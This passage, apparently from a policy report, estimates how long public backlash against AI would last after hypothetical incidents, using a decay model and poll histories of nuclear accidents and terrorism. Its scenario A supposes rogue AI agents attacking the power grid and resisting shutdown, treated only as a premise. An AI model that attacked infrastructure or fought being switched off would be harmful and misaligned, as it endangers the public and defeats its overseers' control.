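OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The protesters were furious with OpenAI because they wanted to keep using its product. After scenario A, some users could denounce, in the same week, both a developer and the government that switched off its chatbot.

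People who use AI reluctantly may be even angrier. One student in Oh and colleagues' study said his professor had told him to use a chatbot for paperwork, and another said that people who didn't use one were only hurting themselves. In September's CBS News poll, more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, though they also tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Workers who expect both have reason to resent AI even as they keep using it.

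An outage can also show people a dependence they hadn't noticed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike. Yet CrowdStrike's gross retention rate, the share of subscription revenue it keeps from existing customers, was 97% that autumn. Its customers wanted compensation and safer updates more than they wanted to leave. Scenario A could produce similar demands on a larger scale, such as manual backups for power stations and a right to move one's data to another AI provider.

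### Claims that the country can't stop

After scenario A, AI companies and security firms would probably argue that engineers needed AI to repair the damage. AI tools could help search thousands of computers for traces of the rogue agents, but they would be less necessary for restoring electricity. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restored almost all of it by the next morning with procedures that don't depend on advanced AI. Restarting the grid would take longer if agents were still attacking it, but the attack would also be a reason to keep other agents away from the controls.

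The argument about China has more supporters, including the Trump administration, AI executives, politicians in both parties and most of the public. It is strongest against a long training halt that only one country observes. It is a weak reason to keep a faulty agent connected to a power station, since a rival gains nothing when that agent is switched off. Officials who hear either claim during the blackout could ask grid operators which AI tools they are using and what would happen if those tools were turned off.

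## How quickly a backlash fades

A government that doesn't want to restrict AI after a disaster could set up an inquiry and wait for people to calm down instead of trying to win the argument. Whether that works depends on how long the anger lasts, and some parts of a backlash last much longer than others.

### Four clocks

Media attention usually fades first, because editors need something new to report. The number of people who still come to meetings and marches tends to shrink soon afterwards, because taking part takes time and money. The public gives the issue less priority as other problems become more urgent. Negative opinions of AI can last longest, since holding them takes no effort.

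Fear of terrorism shows that an issue can lose salience while many people still worry about it. In October 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* (2009). By June 2009 only 1% did, although 36% still worried that they or a relative would become a victim. In August 2026 the share naming it was below 1%, while 37% were still worried, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

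Membership can also collapse while opposition remains common. When Niigata's assembly backed the restart of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in December 2025, just over 300 protesters stood outside, according to The Star's *Clear path for nuclear comeback* (2025). But most residents thought the restart was premature.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of fading interest, the issue-attention cycle, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. Next they learn that fixing it would cost a lot and take away something many of them enjoy. Some get discouraged, others get bored or avoid the subject, and a newer problem draws their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only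 occasional attention, but usually more than it had before the alarm.

Downs thought only some problems follow this path. Those problems usually hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many people, and are no longer exciting. AI would have the first two traits soon after scenario A, once power was back and people were using chatbots again. A machine that fights back makes a better story than smog, so AI might hold the public's interest for longer.

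Downs based the cycle on his own impressions, so others had to test it. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. This is only indirect support for Downs's claim that attention doesn't return to its old level, because a government agency can outlast the public concern that led to it. Nisbet (2006) noted that several studies had found waves of media attention, but that researchers had done little to specify or test what causes them.

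### A simple model

Downs gave no lengths for his stages, so a forecast needs a formula. One simple choice splits the first drop in support into a part that lasts and a part that fades at a steady rate:

drop remaining after time t = D × [p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h)]

Here D is the initial drop, p is the share of it that lasts, and h is the half-life of the rest. Suppose a disaster cuts support for a technology by 15 points, 30% of the drop lasts, and the rest has a half-life of six months. After a year, or two half-lives, a quarter of the temporary part is left, so the remaining drop is 15 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 7 points.

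| Points of the drop remaining | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, h = 6 months | 9.8 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Half-life doubled to 12 months | 11.9 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Lasting share doubled to 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |

In the first six months, doubling the half-life matters about as much as doubling the lasting share. After five years, doubling the half-life adds only 0.3 points, while doubling the lasting share adds 4.5. Planners therefore need both numbers for the next few months, but mainly the lasting share for the next decade. The lasting share is harder to estimate because it takes years of polls.

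### Nuclear power over four decades

The Harris polls after Three Mile Island allow a rough estimate of h, the half-life. By August 1979, the lead held by supporters of new reactors had regained 18 of the 25 points it had lost. If the whole drop was temporary, the half-life was about two and a half months. If part of it was permanent, the half-life was shorter. The curve stopped fitting that autumn, when the recovery disappeared around the time of the commission's report. In January 1980, the lead was still down 14 points.

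Opinion kept getting worse over the next two decades. By March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more reactors and 26% were in favour, according to Rosa, who thinks Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public into a hostile one. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* reports instead that favourable views of nuclear energy dipped slightly in 1986 and were higher by the autumn. Bisconti is a pollster close to the industry, but the disagreement may also come from differences in the poll questions. In an Associated Press poll taken twenty years after Three Mile Island and reported by the Los Angeles Times, 45% supported using nuclear energy, compared with the 26% who favoured more reactors.

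By the 2020s nuclear power was popular again. Bisconti Research (2026) found 77% of Americans in favour and 23% opposed. Only 30% were strongly in favour and 5% strongly opposed, so about two thirds held a mild view that another accident might easily change. *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) reports that other pollsters also found high support, though their results sometimes differed widely. In Austria, where opposition to reactors predates Chernobyl, the share opposed fell from 78% in 2016 to 43% in a later survey, according to the Hungarian think tank Századvég.

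A temporary reaction with a half-life of months would have vanished long before 2016, so the opposition that faded in Austria was the kind that had seemed permanent. The share p is therefore better understood as the share that lasts until people have a new reason to want the technology, such as climate change or expensive gas.

Japan is an even worse fit for a smooth curve. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun has polled people on restarting reactors every year since 2013. Support was 28% that year and stayed at roughly 30% for most of the following decade (National Herald, *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*, 2026). It jumped 13 points in 2022–23, when fuel prices rose, and then levelled off. Support was 50% in 2024 (The Asahi Shimbun, 2024) and 51% in February 2026, with 35% opposed (NAMPA, *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants*, 2026).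 An exponential curve falls fastest at the start, so a half-life can't describe opinion that barely moved for most of a decade and then jumped.

Other Japanese polls suggest a weaker recovery. In December 2025, 44.7% of respondents supported restarting nuclear plants, slightly fewer than in July 2022, and 29.2% had no opinion or didn't know (Jiji Press, *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants*, 2025). Building new reactors was less popular than restarting old ones. In August 2022, 58% opposed building or expanding plants and 34% were in favour (Jeong, *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*). Student enrolment has not recovered. National Herald reports that 177 students enrolled in nuclear courses in 2024, compared with 317 before the disaster, though the number had already halved since the early 1990s.

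### Fear of terrorism after September 2001

Gallup's polls on terrorism are the best for estimating both numbers, because they began before the attacks and were repeated every week or two when alarm was highest. Gallup's *Terrorism* shows that 24% of Americans were worried about becoming a victim in April 2000 and 58% on the night of September 11, 2001. Worry dipped, then peaked at 59% in early October, perhaps because the first anthrax case had just become public. It fell to 43% two weeks later and to 35% by late November.

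Fear then levelled off, averaging about 40% across the 37 polls from 2002 to 2021, with no clear downward trend. Fear was 19 points above that average in early October and 3 points above it two weeks later, so the temporary part had a half-life of about a week. About 16 points of the 35-point rise lasted for two decades, so p, the share of the rise that lasted, was about 0.46. But p depends heavily on the baseline, and falls to about a quarter if the baseline is 34%, the average of Gallup's five polls between 1995 and 2000.

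Fear faded differently after an American bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Carroll (2005) reports that 42% were worried a few days after the bombing, 35% a year later and 24% after five years. If 24% was the normal level, the worry above that level halved about every 17 months, and hardly any of it was left after five years.

A Cato Institute paper suggests that fear of Islamist terrorism lasted because Americans saw it as the work of a large, hostile and rather mysterious international conspiracy, so each quiet year did little to reassure them. Their fear resembled fear of communists during the Cold War more than fear of domestic terrorists. The theory is hard to test with so few cases, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also kept terrorism in the news. If the theory is right, fear of AI would last longer when people imagined a hidden network of rogue agents than when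 they saw one faulty product that engineers had switched off.

The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem fell from 46% in October 2001 to 1% in June 2009, an average half-life of about 17 months. The decline was probably slower at first and faster at the end, when the financial crisis became a more pressing concern.

### What prolongs a backlash and what shortens it

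New incidents most reliably revive concern. Fourteen years after the September 11 attacks, with the Islamic State group in the news, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about future attacks rose by 12 points in a year, according to Gallup (2015). Even an incident that hurts no one can revive concern. According to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026), falsified earthquake data at Japan's Hamaoka plant renewed doubts about safety just before the election of February 2026, though many parties had by then become more tolerant of nuclear power.

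Official reports and trials bring an old disaster back into the news, often at a time that neither campaigners nor the industry chose. The report on Three Mile Island came seven months after the accident, and an Indian court gave its verdict on Bhopal after 25 years. Anniversaries are more predictable, but they draw less coverage as the years pass. The Cato Institute (2016) found that coverage of terrorism around the September 11 anniversary was 2.37 times the daily average in 2002–2006 and 1.88 times in 2012–2016.

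Permanent organizations make use of anniversaries. For the fifteenth anniversary of the Fukushima accident, the environmental group FoE Japan published *福島の今とエネルギーの未来 2026* (2026), with chapters on evacuees, thyroid cancer and the release of treated water into the sea. Visible victims matter because they give reporters a reason to return each March, as evacuees who still can't go home do. A blackout can kill people, but it doesn't leave empty towns for reporters to visit.

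The sociologist Allan Mazur wrote that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Coverage may cause opposition or result from it, since reporters also write more about subjects that already worry their readers.

The simplest reason a backlash fades quickly is that no further disaster follows. In May 2011, just after American forces killed Osama bin Laden, 62% of Americans expected a terrorist attack in the coming weeks. No major attack followed, and by August the figure had fallen to 38%, close to its 2009 level (Gallup, 2011). A competing crisis also draws attention away from the original danger, even if nobody changes their mind about it.

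Rising energy prices can change public opinion about nuclear power. In March 2022, electricity prices were surging in Japan and officials were warning of shortages in Tokyo. That month, 53% of respondents to a Nikkei poll said reactors should restart if they were safe, up from 44% the previous September, according to The Japan Times (2022). AI has no obvious equivalent of an energy shortage. The nearest might be a shortage of staff or a visible military lead for China.

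Generational change also helps a backlash fade, but slowly. In the 2026 Asahi poll, 66% of people aged 18 to 29, who were children or teenagers in 2011, supported reactor restarts. In the United States, 28% of people under 30 worried about becoming a victim of terrorism in August 2026, compared with 44% of those 65 and older (Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026)). But if new voters replace 1.5% of the electorate each year and are 30 points more favourable than the people they replace, support rises by less than half a point a year, which is too slow to explain Japan's 13-point jump. Many young Japanese are also undecided. *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (Nagata, 2026) found that a record share of respondents, about a third, answered "don't know" about the future use of nuclear power, and that the rise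 was sharpest among those 24 and younger.

### Ranges for scenarios A and C

The estimates below assume that AI causes no second serious incident within the year, that engineers can show the agents are gone, and that no war or deep recession intervenes. "Left after a year" is the share of the initial rise in coverage, opposition, salience or membership that would remain.

| Scenario and clock | Half-life of the temporary part | Lasting share | Left after a year |
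|---|---|---|---|
| A: media attention | 2–6 weeks | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| A: opinion | 1 week–18 months | 25–60% | 25–85% |
| A: salience | 6–18 months | 0–10% | 25–67% |
| A: active membership | 2–6 months | 10–30% | 11–48% |
| C: media attention | 3–10 days | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| C: opinion | 1–3 months | 0–30% | 0–34% |
| C: salience | 2–8 weeks | 0–5% | 0–6% |
| C: active membership | 1–2 months | 5–15% | 5–16% |

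The figures for opinion in scenario A come from the cases above. The half-life was about a week for fear of terrorism in 2001 and 17 months after Oklahoma City. The lasting share ranges from the lower estimate for terrorism to slightly more than what remained, in January 1980, of the drop after Three Mile Island. The salience figures are based on terrorism alone, with a shorter lower limit because wars kept terrorism on people's minds. The figures for media attention and membership are guesses, and so is most of scenario C.

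If scenario A raised the share of Americans who want to stop developing powerful AI by 10 to 20 points, about 3 to 17 of those points would remain after a year, and 3 to 13 after five years. For elections, it matters more how many people consider AI the country's top problem. If 40% did so after a blackout in February 2027, between 4% and 20% would still do so at the presidential election in November 2028. Even 4% would be higher than AI's share in the polls before the 2026 midterms.

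In scenario C, opposition would rise by at most 3 points, so no more than about one point of the increase would remain after a year. An ordinary poll couldn't detect a change that small. The only lasting effect might be a few dozen new activists.

### Why AI may not follow the curve

These ranges all assume a single event with no further incidents, but AI incidents may recur within weeks. Suppose a breach occurs every two months and each one raises opposition by 2 points, with the same p and h as in the worked example. After a year and six breaches, opposition would be up by almost 8 points, slightly more than would remain from a single 15-point shock.

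People may also get used to breaches. If each breach moved opinion half as much as the one before, the total after a year would be only about 2 points. In 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation barely moved the polls, which fits habituation or indifference better than shifts in opinion that add up. Neither event killed anyone, so the effects of repeated deadly incidents could still add up.

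AI may also change before a public inquiry ends. When the Three Mile Island commission reported, seven months after the accident, Americans were still getting electricity from reactors much like the one that had failed. Seven months after scenario A, the developer could have withdrawn the model and released a successor. The developer would surely say that the findings described an obsolete product, and many customers would accept that, so concern would fade faster.

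The same delay could hurt the developer if the successor were more capable and nobody could show that it was safer. If an inquiry then found a flaw common to all such models, the danger would have grown since the blackout. Investigators would have to test both models to learn whether the new one was safer or more dangerous, and few inquiries have the power to do that.
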